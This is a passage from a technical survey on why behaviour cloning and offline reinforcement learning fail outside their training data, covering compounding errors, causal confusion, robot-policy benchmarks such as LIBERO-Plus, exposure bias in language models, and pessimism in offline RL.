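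Without control, system 1 settles because a link between the two directions pulls deviations back. The expert's actions in the familiar direction cancel this link, so a learner that copies them accurately there loses this correction, which it would have kept by doing nothing.

A small first deviation is hard to avoid. In the full construction, half of the episodes start in a separate region, where the expert's action follows a curved function that N recordings cannot fully determine. The expert's action takes the system exactly to the target. The learner's action is slightly off and leaves a small deviation in the unfamiliar direction. If e_N is the average error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's states, the loss in operation is at least of order

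min(1.05^H × e_N, a cap that depends on how sharply the policy may vary)

For H = 100, the factor 1.05^H is about 130. Adding the same random noise in every state does not help. The result holds for behaviour cloning, offline reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning, provided they use only the expert's recordings and return a policy of this simple kind.

A more complicated policy can keep deviations from growing indefinitely. Suppose a one-dimensional system multiplies the deviation by the same factor at every step, either +2 or −2, and the learner doesn't know which. A policy that corrects for +2 on odd steps and −2 on even steps will remove the deviation within two steps, after enlarging it at most fourfold. A policy that remembers the previous step can infer the sign from how the deviation changed.

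For systems that are unstable when left alone, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the loss can still reach order 2^H × e_N, up to a constant cap, for every learning algorithm and every kind of policy. The proof needs enough dimensions to hide the unstable behaviour, about 43 for a horizon of 100.

Simple cloning does work with more varied data. Suppose the expert's states at each step are spread out in all directions, with a smoothly varying probability density, and the expert's policy damps disturbances. If cloning then achieves a sufficiently small error on the expert's states, the loss in operation is at most that error times a factor linear in H, plus a term for the poorly covered fringe of the data, even if the system isn't stable on its own. A smooth policy cannot fit such data well on average and still react wrongly nearby. Random disturbances during the recordings can produce such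 a spread.

Simchowitz and colleagues also ran common methods on their stable construction. Ordinary cloning with squared error (L2 cloning) produced large compounding errors, and it performed worse in operation as training went on, even though its error on held-out expert data fell. A *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting value, did better. Diffusion policies that chose and executed actions in *chunks* of four or eight did better still, and their errors did not grow exponentially.

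In one comparison, on a system designed to make imitation fail, random actions beat every learned policy in the long run because their errors were larger at first but did not accumulate. The experiment shows that the failure in the proof also occurs with real training methods, but it does not measure how often ordinary robots face such systems.

### Why the results do not conflict

Quadratic, horizon-free and exponential results can all be correct because they start from different measures of error and allow different policies.

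| Analysis | What counts as error on the expert's states | Main assumptions | Worst-case growth with the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | The share of steps with a different action | Each step's reward is between 0 and 1 | H², for a fixed error rate |
| Foster and colleagues | The difference between distributions over whole trajectories | The class contains a deterministic expert and shares parameters across steps | None if total reward is fixed, H if each step can pay up to 1 |
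| Simchowitz and colleagues | The average distance between actions | Smooth, deterministic policies, unknown dynamics and narrow data | Exponential, up to a cap |

D² can be large even when the learner's actions are close to the expert's. In the two-system construction, the actions are close but not equal, so D² is at its maximum and the horizon-free bound does not rule out a total loss. The exponential result does not apply to the three-position car, because the learner there chooses from three discrete actions and can copy the expert's choices exactly.

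### Rounding actions into bins

Many robot-control models turn continuous actions into discrete ones, for example by rounding each steering angle to the nearest of a few hundred values. The learner can then match the expert's rounded action exactly, but the robot executes a slightly different action from the one the expert took. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* analyses what happens to these rounding errors over an episode. Let ε_q be the size of the rounding error. If the expert randomises, the expected loss is at most of order

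H√(log(|Π|/δ)/N) + H²ε_q

with probability at least 1 − δ. More demonstrations shrink the first term but leave the second alone. The dependence on H is polynomial rather than exponential, but only under two assumptions about what happens near the expert's path. The system must be exponentially stable, and the policy must be *smooth in probability*: in two states that are close together, it must choose the same action with high probability. After a small deviation, such a policy will most likely do what it would have done on the expert's path.

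This smoothness condition is stricter than the one in the two-system construction, which only requires the policy's action to change gradually with the state. A deterministic policy over continuous actions rarely satisfies it, because even a tiny change in the state usually changes the exact action. Rounding helps because we can then ignore differences of about a bin's width.

For a deterministic expert, the paper also gives a condition under which the H² term disappears. Let L be how much the expert's action changes per unit of change in the state, and suppose action errors of size r can move the state by at most G × r. The condition is that L × G is less than 1, which makes the reaction to a deviation too weak to sustain it. In system 2 above, L is at least 0.95 and G is at least 20, so L × G is at least 19 and the guarantee doesn't apply.

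The method of rounding also matters. Fixed bins limit the rounding error for every possible action. Some systems instead learn a set of representative actions from the demonstrations, which keeps the average error small over the expert's states but may round other actions badly. The paper constructs an example with a stable system and a deterministic expert whose actions change gradually with the state. The average rounding error can be made arbitrarily small, but the policy still loses a constant fraction of H, even though the learner has unlimited data and copies every rounded action perfectly. This happens because the rounded actions lead to states where the learned rounding is poor.

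As a remedy, the paper proposes learning a model of the system along with the policy. The policy runs inside the model, starting from the real initial state, and the robot executes the resulting sequence of actions without adjusting to the states it actually reaches. This keeps the policy's inputs close to the expert's states and reduces the rounding term from H²ε_q to Hε_q. But it requires a model that is accurate over the whole episode and a system stable enough to be controlled without feedback.

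## How trained networks behave in states they were never shown

Many functions can fit the same demonstrations equally well but differ everywhere else. Which one a neural network learns depends on its architecture, its random starting weights and the algorithm that adjusts those weights. Researchers call the resulting tendency to learn some functions rather than others the *inductive bias* of the training procedure. In practice, it determines how the network behaves in states the demonstrations don't cover.

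### Straight lines beyond the data

The clearest results concern *ReLU networks*, whose units compute ReLU(z), equal to z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the output of a trained ReLU network approaches a straight line along any ray leading away from the origin. At distance t, the output's slope is within order 1/t of its final value. The proof covers two-layer networks in the idealised limit of infinitely many units and infinitesimal training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the output became almost perfectly straight along these rays soon after they left the range of the training data.

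As an example, suppose a driver steers back towards the centre of the lane by one degree for every 10 centimetres the car is off it. Let x be the distance from the centre in units of 10 centimetres, and suppose the recordings cover x from −5 to 5. Three small ReLU networks match every recording exactly:

f(x) = x

g(x) = x − ReLU(x − 5)

h(x) = x − 2 × ReLU(x − 5)

Three metres from the centre, where x = 30, f steers 30 degrees back towards the centre, g steers 5 degrees back, and h steers 20 degrees away from it. All three functions are linear there, so each is consistent with the theorem above.

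Xu and colleagues also proved that if the data fit a linear function and extend from the origin in every direction, then with enough examples the network converges to that linear function everywhere. Training therefore selects f, which is right if the driver keeps steering in proportion to the distance. But a driver who never turns the wheel by more than 5 degrees would have produced the same recordings, and f is badly wrong for that driver.

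Expert recordings rarely cover every direction in the input space, because part of an expert's skill is holding some things constant. Xu and colleagues trained networks on data with similar gaps, either fixing one input feature at a single value or restricting some features to one sign. Errors outside the training data grew much larger, even though the correct function was still linear.

The straight lines are specific to ReLU units. Networks built from tanh units, which level off for large inputs, extrapolated tanh functions well but failed on others. The theorems therefore don't predict what a large robot-control model will do in an unfamiliar state, but they show that its behaviour there can follow from the network's design and have no connection to what the expert would have done.

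### When a by-product predicts the action

A state can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar features in a new way. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Expert recordings contain many such pairings, because an expert's actions affect what the expert sees next.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes to illustrate how a policy can match the expert's recorded actions and still fail when it drives. The driver brakes because there is a pedestrian in the road, but a network can learn to brake in response to the light instead. Suppose a recording has 10,000 steps, the driver brakes 20 times for 50 steps each, and the light shows whether the brake was on one step earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong only at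 the first step of each braking and the first step after it, which makes 40 errors, so it matches 99.6 per cent of the recording. When a policy that has learned this rule drives the car, the light is off at the start, so the policy doesn't brake. The light therefore stays off, and the policy never brakes, even for a pedestrian.

This failure, known as *causal confusion*, is different from missing support. A pedestrian ahead with the light off appears 20 times in the recording, and the driver brakes every time. The data contain the right answer, but 20 steps have little effect on an average over 10,000. More data, or more weight on the moments when the action changes, could correct the rule, which is essentially how Spencer and colleagues replied to de Haan and colleagues. If the light were also on in every recorded image of a pedestrian, the data could not show whether the driver brakes for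 the pedestrian or the light, and support would be missing as well.

De Haan and colleagues tested how much damage such cues do by training pairs of policies on two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. Both policies in a pair had the same architecture and demonstrations, but one also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a small symbol drawn on the screen. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. The policies that didn't receive the previous action earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that did needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that received the previous action had the lower error on held-out demonstrations but still earned less when it played.

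Wang and colleagues trained networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions more accurately than one that didn't, but it drove worse.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
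| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can run with any subset of its input features switched off, then finding the right subset. One way to find it is to let the policy act with different subsets and compare total rewards. On MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the true causes within tens of episodes. The other way is to ask the expert about states in which the subsets lead to different actions. This worked on the same two tasks but not on the Atari games.

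Both methods need information that the recordings lack. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) get it by varying the starting state of episodes, which requires neither an expert to question nor a reward. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a method that uses only the recordings but assumes that the misleading feature is the previous action.

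### Evidence from driving

Driving was one of the first uses of behaviour cloning. In 1989, Pomerleau's ALVINN, a shallow neural network, followed a road using input from a camera and a laser range finder. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale at the self-driving company Waymo found that cloning was still not enough with far more data, about 26 million examples, equivalent to 60 days of continuous driving. Their network received a top-down drawing of the road, traffic lights and nearby vehicles, so it did not have to interpret camera images.

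The cloned policy stopped at stop signs and red lights and kept to its lane in simulation. The researchers then tested it in 20 variations where it started off-centre and pointing the wrong way as it approached a curve, and it recovered in none of them.

The next experiment added synthetic recordings. Each was a real trajectory altered so that, at its midpoint, the car was shifted by up to half a metre in each direction and turned by up to 60 degrees, then followed a smooth path back. A policy trained with these examples recovered in 10 of 20 cases, the ones with lower starting speeds. The final version recovered in all 20, but it also had penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, and it was trained without the imitation objective on a random half of the examples. The synthetic data therefore account for only part of the improvement.

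On 10,000 examples of ordinary expert driving, the pure imitation policy predicted the expert's path more accurately than the final version did, so choosing between them by held-out error would have selected the policy that couldn't recover.

Bansal and colleagues also had to deal with causal confusion. A network that sees the car's recent motion can learn to stop at stop signs only when the car is already slowing down. They hid the past motion in half of the training examples, including those for the pure clone, so the clone's failure to recover was an additional problem.

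*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) measured how driving policies cloned from an expert cope with new places and with traffic. The expert was a program with full knowledge of a simulated town. An episode succeeded if the car reached its goal in time without a significant collision. The table gives success rates for the paper's best policy, which learned from 10 hours of driving.

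| Traffic | Training town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

New scenery alone reduced performance by 7 points. Dense traffic reduced it by 55 points even in the familiar town, perhaps because other vehicles and pedestrians can be arranged in so many ways that few arrangements recur.

More recordings from the same town did not help much. In a comparison of 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. One reason was a failure called the inertia problem. A stopped car in the recordings nearly always stays stopped at the next step, so a network can learn that low speed is a reason not to accelerate. As the amount of data grew, a larger share of episodes failed because the car stood still. Also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image raised success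 in an empty new town from 66 to 90 per cent, but some cars still failed to start.

Codevilla and colleagues also trained two policies that differed only in their random seed. In dense traffic in the new town, one tended to run into other vehicles, while the other tended to stop when nothing was in the way. Both habits were compatible with the demonstrations, and the random seed determined which one each policy learned. Starting from a network already trained to recognise everyday images reduced the variation between training runs substantially in an empty town, but only slightly in dense traffic.

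### Robots that take written instructions

Many current robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers typically start with a network trained on images and text, then train it on robot demonstrations. A common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Good models succeed more than 95 per cent of the time. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO tests models on the same tasks they were trained on, with barely visible differences in where the objects start.

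In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for three of the models.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
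| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

These changes are imposed on the robot, whereas a cloned driver drifts off the road through its own actions. The altered starting pose is the closest to this, because it puts the arm somewhere the demonstrator's arm did not begin. It was the most damaging change for both OpenVLA-OFT and π0.

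A model can score well in the table without having learned a sound rule. OpenVLA-OFT did fairly well with reworded instructions, but on one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. This looks like causal confusion, because if each training scene comes with one task, the scene predicts the right movements as well as the instruction does.

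Zhou and colleagues removed the target object, and the robot still reached for the object's usual place and closed its gripper on air. They conclude that the models replay memorised movements. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), from a team with several of the same members, notes that such behaviour does not by itself establish memorisation, because a network that had learned a poor rule for using object positions might reach for the same spot.

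Newer models do better on these tests. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that scored 96.75 per cent on LIBERO and, without extra training, 80.03 per cent on LIBERO-Plus. OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6 per cent on LIBERO-Plus a year earlier. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), which expresses movements relative to a local frame inferred from the scene, reached 66.0 per cent when starting poses were changed. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) reports 94.5 per cent with changed cameras and 91.7 per cent with reworded instructions, but smaller gains when the robot or layout was changed.

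The failures reappear in harder tests. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* covers 17 policies and 42 kinds of change, 22 made before the episode starts and 20 made while the robot is working. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

| Policy | No change | Changed beforehand | Changed during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
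| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |

FastWAM scores higher than π0.5 on the unchanged tasks but lower under both kinds of change, so the standard score is a poor predictor of which policy will perform better under such changes.

A state's distance from the training data also matters. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) applies changes at three levels of severity. As the camera moved further from its usual place, the success rate of a model called GR00T N1.7 fell from 63 to 46 to 29 per cent. Changes in brightness produced no such trend.

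Combined changes can lower a policy's score more than their separate effects suggest. Fei and colleagues found this for OpenVLA-OFT across pairs of changes. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a larger effect, in which five policies scored between 70 and 99 per cent under each of two changes and between 9 and 13 per cent under both. If the two changes caused failures independently, OpenVLA-OFT should have scored about 66 per cent, but it scored 12.5. However, the benchmark has eight test tasks, and all five policies scored close to one in eight, so the combination may have made most of the tasks impossible.

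Simulated tests also leave out much of what can go wrong with a physical robot. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) describes trials on a real robot with a different tablecloth, dimmer light from one side and new object positions. Most failures of the policy trained only by imitation, on 50 demonstrations, were narrow misses at the last stage of the task.

### How far varied data help

Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful trajectories with varied cameras, layouts and other conditions, and trained an OpenVLA-OFT model further on them. Its overall success rate on LIBERO-Plus was 79.5 per cent, compared with 67.9 per cent for a version without this training. With changed cameras, the rate was 92.8 per cent, compared with 55.6 per cent. With changed starting poses, it was only 30.3 per cent, compared with 21.7 per cent.

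Much of this benefit seems specific to the changes in the training data. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes an OpenVLA-OFT model trained on LIBERO-Plus data. When LIBERO-Pro2.0's own changes were in place from the start, this model averaged 59.2 per cent, compared with 59.3 per cent for the comparable model without the extra data.

A small amount of well-chosen data can still make a large difference. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* trained π0.5 further on eight tasks, with ten trajectories each, covering five kinds of change. On tasks left out of this training, average success under those changes rose from 47.9 to 70.1 per cent. Over two thirds of the gain came from tests with an obstacle in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8 to 96.3 per cent. For camera changes, it rose only from 8.1 to 20.8 per cent. A few demonstrations can show how to go around an obstacle, but moving the camera alters how every image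 relates to every movement.

### Language models as imitators of text

The first stage of training a language model, called *pretraining*, is behaviour cloning applied to text. The state is the text so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or part of one), and the experts are the people who wrote the text. During pretraining, everything before the next token comes from the original document, but as the model generates text, more and more of it comes from the model itself. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) defines *exposure bias* as this mismatch.

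Language models have two advantages over the cloned driver. Their training data cover far more than one expert's path, since human writing includes failed attempts, arguments and corrections as well as polished work. Mistakes in text are also often easy to undo. A model can write that its last line was wrong and try again, provided it detects the error and has not already done something irreversible, such as deleting a file.

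Broad training data also cause a problem. A document that already contains many errors is likely to contain more, so a model that imitates such documents accurately will make further mistakes. The data include these bad states, but the people who wrote those passages were not acting as experts.

In recent tests, errors were common over several turns. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, on tasks that required software tools. Errors occurred in 79 per cent of its runs on one benchmark and 96 per cent on another, and the model often failed to recover from them. In *IMUG-Bench* (2026), models produced text and images over several turns. Image scores fell from turn to turn for almost all of the models, while text scores showed no consistent trend. *IMUG-Bench* attributes the decline to exposure bias, but each new image also has to stay consistent with a longer series of earlier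 ones, which would lower scores even if the earlier images were flawless.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that separated these explanations. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn.

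The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. The largest models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but their accuracy at that turn fell as the share of errors rose. The text was the same length in each case, so the errors must have caused the decline. Larger models handled long histories better but were just as susceptible to errors in them.

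Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because the models had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations, and because their reasoning started afresh at each turn without referring to earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models without such reasoning. This keeps the model out of the bad state but does not improve its behaviour there.

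## Why offline reinforcement learning overvalues untried actions

Offline reinforcement learning selects the actions with the highest estimated reward, so unlike behaviour cloning, it has to estimate the value of actions the expert didn't take. Those estimates rely entirely on the network's extrapolation. If training overestimates an untried action and selects it over the expert's, a reward-maximising driver can leave the expert's states even without copying errors.

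### How a guess becomes a training target

Many offline methods build on *Q-learning*. It learns a function Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less: a *discount factor* γ, slightly below 1, shrinks a reward t steps away to γ^t of its size. Each recorded step consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′. The update moves Q(s, a) towards the target

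r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Everything in this formula comes from the data except a′. The maximum runs over all actions in s′, including ones nobody took there. For those actions, Q(s′, a′) is whatever the network happens to output.

Suppose the three-position car drives on indefinitely and γ is 0.99. Always steering straight is then worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, and no policy can be worth more. A turn in the centre is worth at most 1 + 0 + 0.99² × 100 = 99.01, if the car comes straight back. But the recordings contain no turns, so the network might put the value of turning left at 105. The greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimate, now turns left, and the target for steering straight becomes

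1 + 0.99 × 105 = 104.95

The error has spread from an action with no records to an action with 100,000 correct records. Further training on the same data won't remove it, because the data contains no record of what happens after a turn.

The estimates can rise much further if the network's outputs for the two actions move together. If the estimate for the turn is always 5 higher than the estimate for steering straight, they settle at 600 and 595, since 1 + 0.99 × 600 = 595. If it is always 2 per cent higher, both estimates grow without limit, because 0.99 × 1.02 is more than 1.

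This can happen even if the network does not overestimate values on average. Suppose the estimates for the left and right turns are independent, and each is equally likely to be 6 too high or 6 too low. There is then a three in four chance that at least one exceeds 100, and taking the maximum will select it.

A learner that can act corrects such errors by trying the turn. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that online algorithms often use optimism because it leads them to states and actions that their data don't yet cover. Offline, the optimistic estimate stays untested until somebody deploys the policy.

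### Failure on a million expert steps

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named this problem *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They trained DDPG on three fixed datasets from the simulated robot Hopper. DDPG is a standard algorithm in which a policy network learns to output the actions that a value network scores highly.

The first dataset held everything another agent experienced over a million steps of training, with a lot of noise added to its actions for variety. The second grew while two agents trained on it at the same time, but only one of them chose the actions. The third held a million steps from a fully trained agent acting as the expert.

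In all three cases the offline learner did much worse than the agent that produced the data. The second case is the most telling because both used the same algorithm and the same data. When the agent that produced the data overestimated an action, it could try the action and add the result to the data, but the offline learner could not. On the expert data, the offline policy soon began to take actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. The expert data was good enough to learn from, since behaviour cloning did best of all on expert data in a later comparison in the same paper.

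### Solving the wrong environment

Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that Q-learning on fixed data, with values stored in a table, converges to the optimal values of an altered decision process built from the dataset. In this process, if a state-action pair appears in the data, the next state follows the recorded frequencies. A pair that never appears leads to an extra final state and gives a single reward equal to the pair's initial value in the table.

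In the car's altered process, turning gives a reward of 105 and ends the drive. Steering straight once and then turning has a return of 104.95, so the best policy is to turn at once. Q-learning correctly finds this policy, but the altered process is not the real environment. If the table's values had started at zero, the best policy would have been to steer straight. This simple fix doesn't work for a neural network, because training it on recorded state-action pairs also changes its outputs for unrecorded ones.

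In a deterministic environment, the altered process gives the exact value of a policy under every reward function if and only if the data include the action the policy takes in each state it reaches. Fujimoto and colleagues call such a policy *batch-constrained*. One record of each of these state-action pairs is enough, but an unlimited number may be needed if the environment is random.

Q-learning can also take its maximum over only the actions recorded in each state. If the environment is deterministic and the records form unbroken trajectories, it then converges to the best batch-constrained policy, meaning one that takes only actions recorded in each state. From any recorded state, this policy does at least as well as the one that produced the data. But if the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the only batch-constrained policy is the expert's own.

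Exact repeats are rare when states and actions vary continuously, so the practical algorithm, *BCQ* (batch-constrained deep Q-learning), considers actions that are likely given the data, even if they were never recorded. A generative model trained on the data proposes several actions for the current state. A second network may adjust each of them within a small range, and the policy takes the one with the highest value estimate. Two value networks produce the estimates, and the lower one gets more weight. BCQ is close to behaviour cloning with one proposal and no adjustment, and approaches ordinary Q-learning when proposals and adjustments are unlimited. It matched or beat the agent that produced the data in every task Fujimoto and colleagues tried.

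*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) describes a simpler version for discrete actions. This version allows an action only if the ratio of its estimated probability to that of the most likely action exceeds a fixed threshold. If a driver steers straight 90 per cent of the time and left 9 per cent, the ratio for steering left is 0.1, so a threshold of 0.05 allows it and a threshold of 0.3 rules it out.

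They tested it on Atari games with 10 million steps from a single, partly trained agent. Standard algorithms and earlier offline algorithms both did poorly. Agarwal and colleagues had reported that standard algorithms can do well offline on Atari, but their 50 million steps came from an agent's whole training history, which contains many different policies. The greater variety of their data probably explains much of the difference in results.

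### How much coverage is enough

Let d_π(s, a) be how often policy π visits a state-action pair, and d_D(s, a) the pair's share of the data. The *concentrability coefficient* of π is

C_π = the largest value of d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a), over all pairs that π visits

If a state-action pair makes up 10 per cent of π's steps but only 1 per cent of the data, C_π is at least 10. If the pair never appears in the data, C_π is infinite. With finitely many states and actions, C_π is therefore finite exactly when positivity holds for π, and a larger value means thinner overlap.

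Many early guarantees for offline reinforcement learning assume that one finite bound on C_π holds for every policy. The data must then cover everything that any policy could reach, including the ditch. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) require a bound only for the optimal policy, whose coefficient they call C\*. For the recordings of the car that always steers straight, C\* is 1, while the all-policy coefficient is infinite.

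### Pessimism

If the data cover only good policies, the algorithm may overestimate the value of other policies and choose one of them by mistake. *Pessimism* reduces this risk by lowering value estimates in proportion to how poorly the data support them.

Rashidinejad and colleagues begin with a single repeated decision, with rewards between 0 and 1. One action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the others give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the data contain only one trial of an inferior action and it happened to give 1, that action has the highest average reward. The researchers prove that for any sample size of 500 or more, there is a problem of this general kind where the best action makes up over 90 per cent of the data, yet choosing the action with the highest average gives an expected reward almost 0.3 below the best action's.

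Their remedy is to choose the action with the highest *lower confidence bound*:

r̂(a) − √(log(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a)))

Here r̂(a) is the average reward of action a, N(a) is the number of times it appears, |A| is the number of actions, and δ is the accepted risk that the margin is too small for some action. With two actions and δ = 0.05, an action with an average reward of 0.5 over 900 trials scores 0.45. An action that gave a reward of 1 in its only trial scores −0.48. An action with no trials scores −1 by definition.

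For sequences of decisions, the algorithm subtracts a similar penalty from the estimated reward of each step before it plans. A plan then also loses value if a well-recorded action leads to a poorly recorded state. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced *CQL*, a version for neural networks that replaces visit counts with an added term in the training objective. This term lowers value estimates for actions in general and raises them for the recorded ones.

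Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the lower-bound method adapts to the kind of data it receives. For a single decision in each of |S| states, with N records, the expected loss is at most of order

√(|S|(C\* − 1)/N) + |S|/N

ignoring logarithmic factors, and no method has a better worst-case guarantee. The first term is the cost of telling good actions from bad ones, and it vanishes for expert-only data. The second comes from states where the best action never appears in the data. With 10 states and 1,000 records, the expression is 0.01 when C\* is 1 and 0.11 when C\* is 2. The algorithm doesn't need to know C\* in advance.

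For sequences of decisions and expert-only data, they prove that every method can lose on the order of |S|/((1 − γ)²N). Since 1/(1 − γ) corresponds to the horizon H, this matches the |S|H²/N rate for behaviour cloning. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) prove a matching result for tasks with a capped total reward in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*. Rewards therefore don't improve the worst case when the data come exactly from an optimal policy.

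### Overlap for the best policy only

Statisticians who learn treatment rules from data have usually assumed *uniform overlap*, meaning that every treatment had at least some minimum probability for every kind of patient. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, use pessimism to do without it. Let V(π) be the true value of a rule, V̂(π) its estimate and R(π) a margin of error that holds for all the candidate rules at once with high probability. They choose the rule π̂ with the highest V̂(π) − R(π). If π\* is the best candidate, then

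V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − R(π̂) ≥ V̂(π\*) − R(π\*) ≥ V(π\*) − 2R(π\*)

The first and last steps hold because the margins are valid, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest score. The margin of the chosen rule does not appear in the final bound, so the loss is at most 2R(π\*), however poorly the data cover the other candidates.

The title uses quotation marks because the best rule still needs overlap. The method also needs the probabilities with which the original decision-makers chose each treatment. A randomised trial provides those probabilities, but ordinary hospital records don't. The method covers one decision per patient, so a choice never changes the next state.

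### Pessimism does not teach recovery

Pessimism solves the car's problem in the centre of the road. The untried turns receive a large penalty, so the car steers straight and earns 100. At the edge, all three actions are untried and receive the same penalty, so pessimism gives no reason to prefer one. The rewards can't be used to distinguish worlds A and B either, because every recorded reward is a 1 for starting in the centre. A pessimistic policy is less likely to steer the car to the edge, but it is no better prepared than a cloned policy if the wind pushes the car there.

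With a neural network, the penalties also affect estimates in states outside the data. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) studies a simulated robot arm that has to reach a central point from different positions on a circle. The right action stays the same when the whole scene is rotated. The training data contain only four positions, 90 degrees apart. When the pessimistic value targets were the same at all four, the policy remained close to optimal at new positions, even with penalties ten times the largest possible return. When the targets differed between positions, performance at new positions fell as the pessimism grew.

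Penalties based on coverage usually differ between positions, because real datasets cover some positions better than others. The network can then learn the pattern of data collection along with the task.

### Where current methods lose performance

Park, Frans and colleagues asked how much of the remaining difficulty comes from states outside the data in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024). They trained policies offline on six simulated tasks, including mazes and dexterous hand movements, then let them continue learning by acting. During this second stage, they measured the squared distance between the policy's action and a near-optimal expert's on three sets of states: the training states, held-out states from the same dataset, and states the policy visited itself.

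In many of the tasks, only the error on states the policy visited fell, while the other two errors stayed flat. It was also the best predictor of performance. Park and colleagues conclude that current methods may already do about as well as they can on the states in the data, and that their behaviour on new states limits their performance.

The Hopper experiments are consistent with this. Their policies were trained with implicit Q-learning, which estimates the best achievable value from recorded actions alone, so untried actions never enter its targets. Addressing overestimation in this way still leaves the problem of unfamiliar states. Distance from one expert's action is also an imperfect measure, because a different action may be just as good.

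In a second experiment, the researchers varied the amount of noise in the expert's actions during data collection. More noise meant worse actions but a wider range of states. On both tasks, guiding a four-legged robot through a maze and turning a pen in a robot hand, performance generally improved as the data covered more states. They advise prioritizing coverage over action quality, particularly around states a good policy is likely to visit.

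Later work again attributes more of the failure to the value estimates. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained standard methods on up to a billion steps of simulated robot data. They checked the data's coverage and left out goals that would have required generalising beyond it. None of the methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the hardest. The suspected cause is that each estimate's training target contains another estimate, so errors accumulate from one estimate to the next.

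A simpler test, using an imaginary combination lock with hundreds or thousands of positions, supports this explanation. One action moves the learner forward and the other sends it back to the start. The data covered the lock evenly, but as the lock got longer, ordinary Q-learning still deteriorated faster than a version that adds up 64 recorded rewards before relying on an estimate. Good coverage removes the guesses about untried actions, but small errors in the estimates for familiar actions can spread through the targets in the same way.

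*Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that standard networks generalise values too broadly with several offline algorithms, and calls this a fundamental bottleneck for policies that must reach a given goal. A different architecture gave much more accurate values. The 2024 result therefore holds for the methods and tasks tested, but doesn't show that value learning is solved.

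### Cases where rewards beat copying

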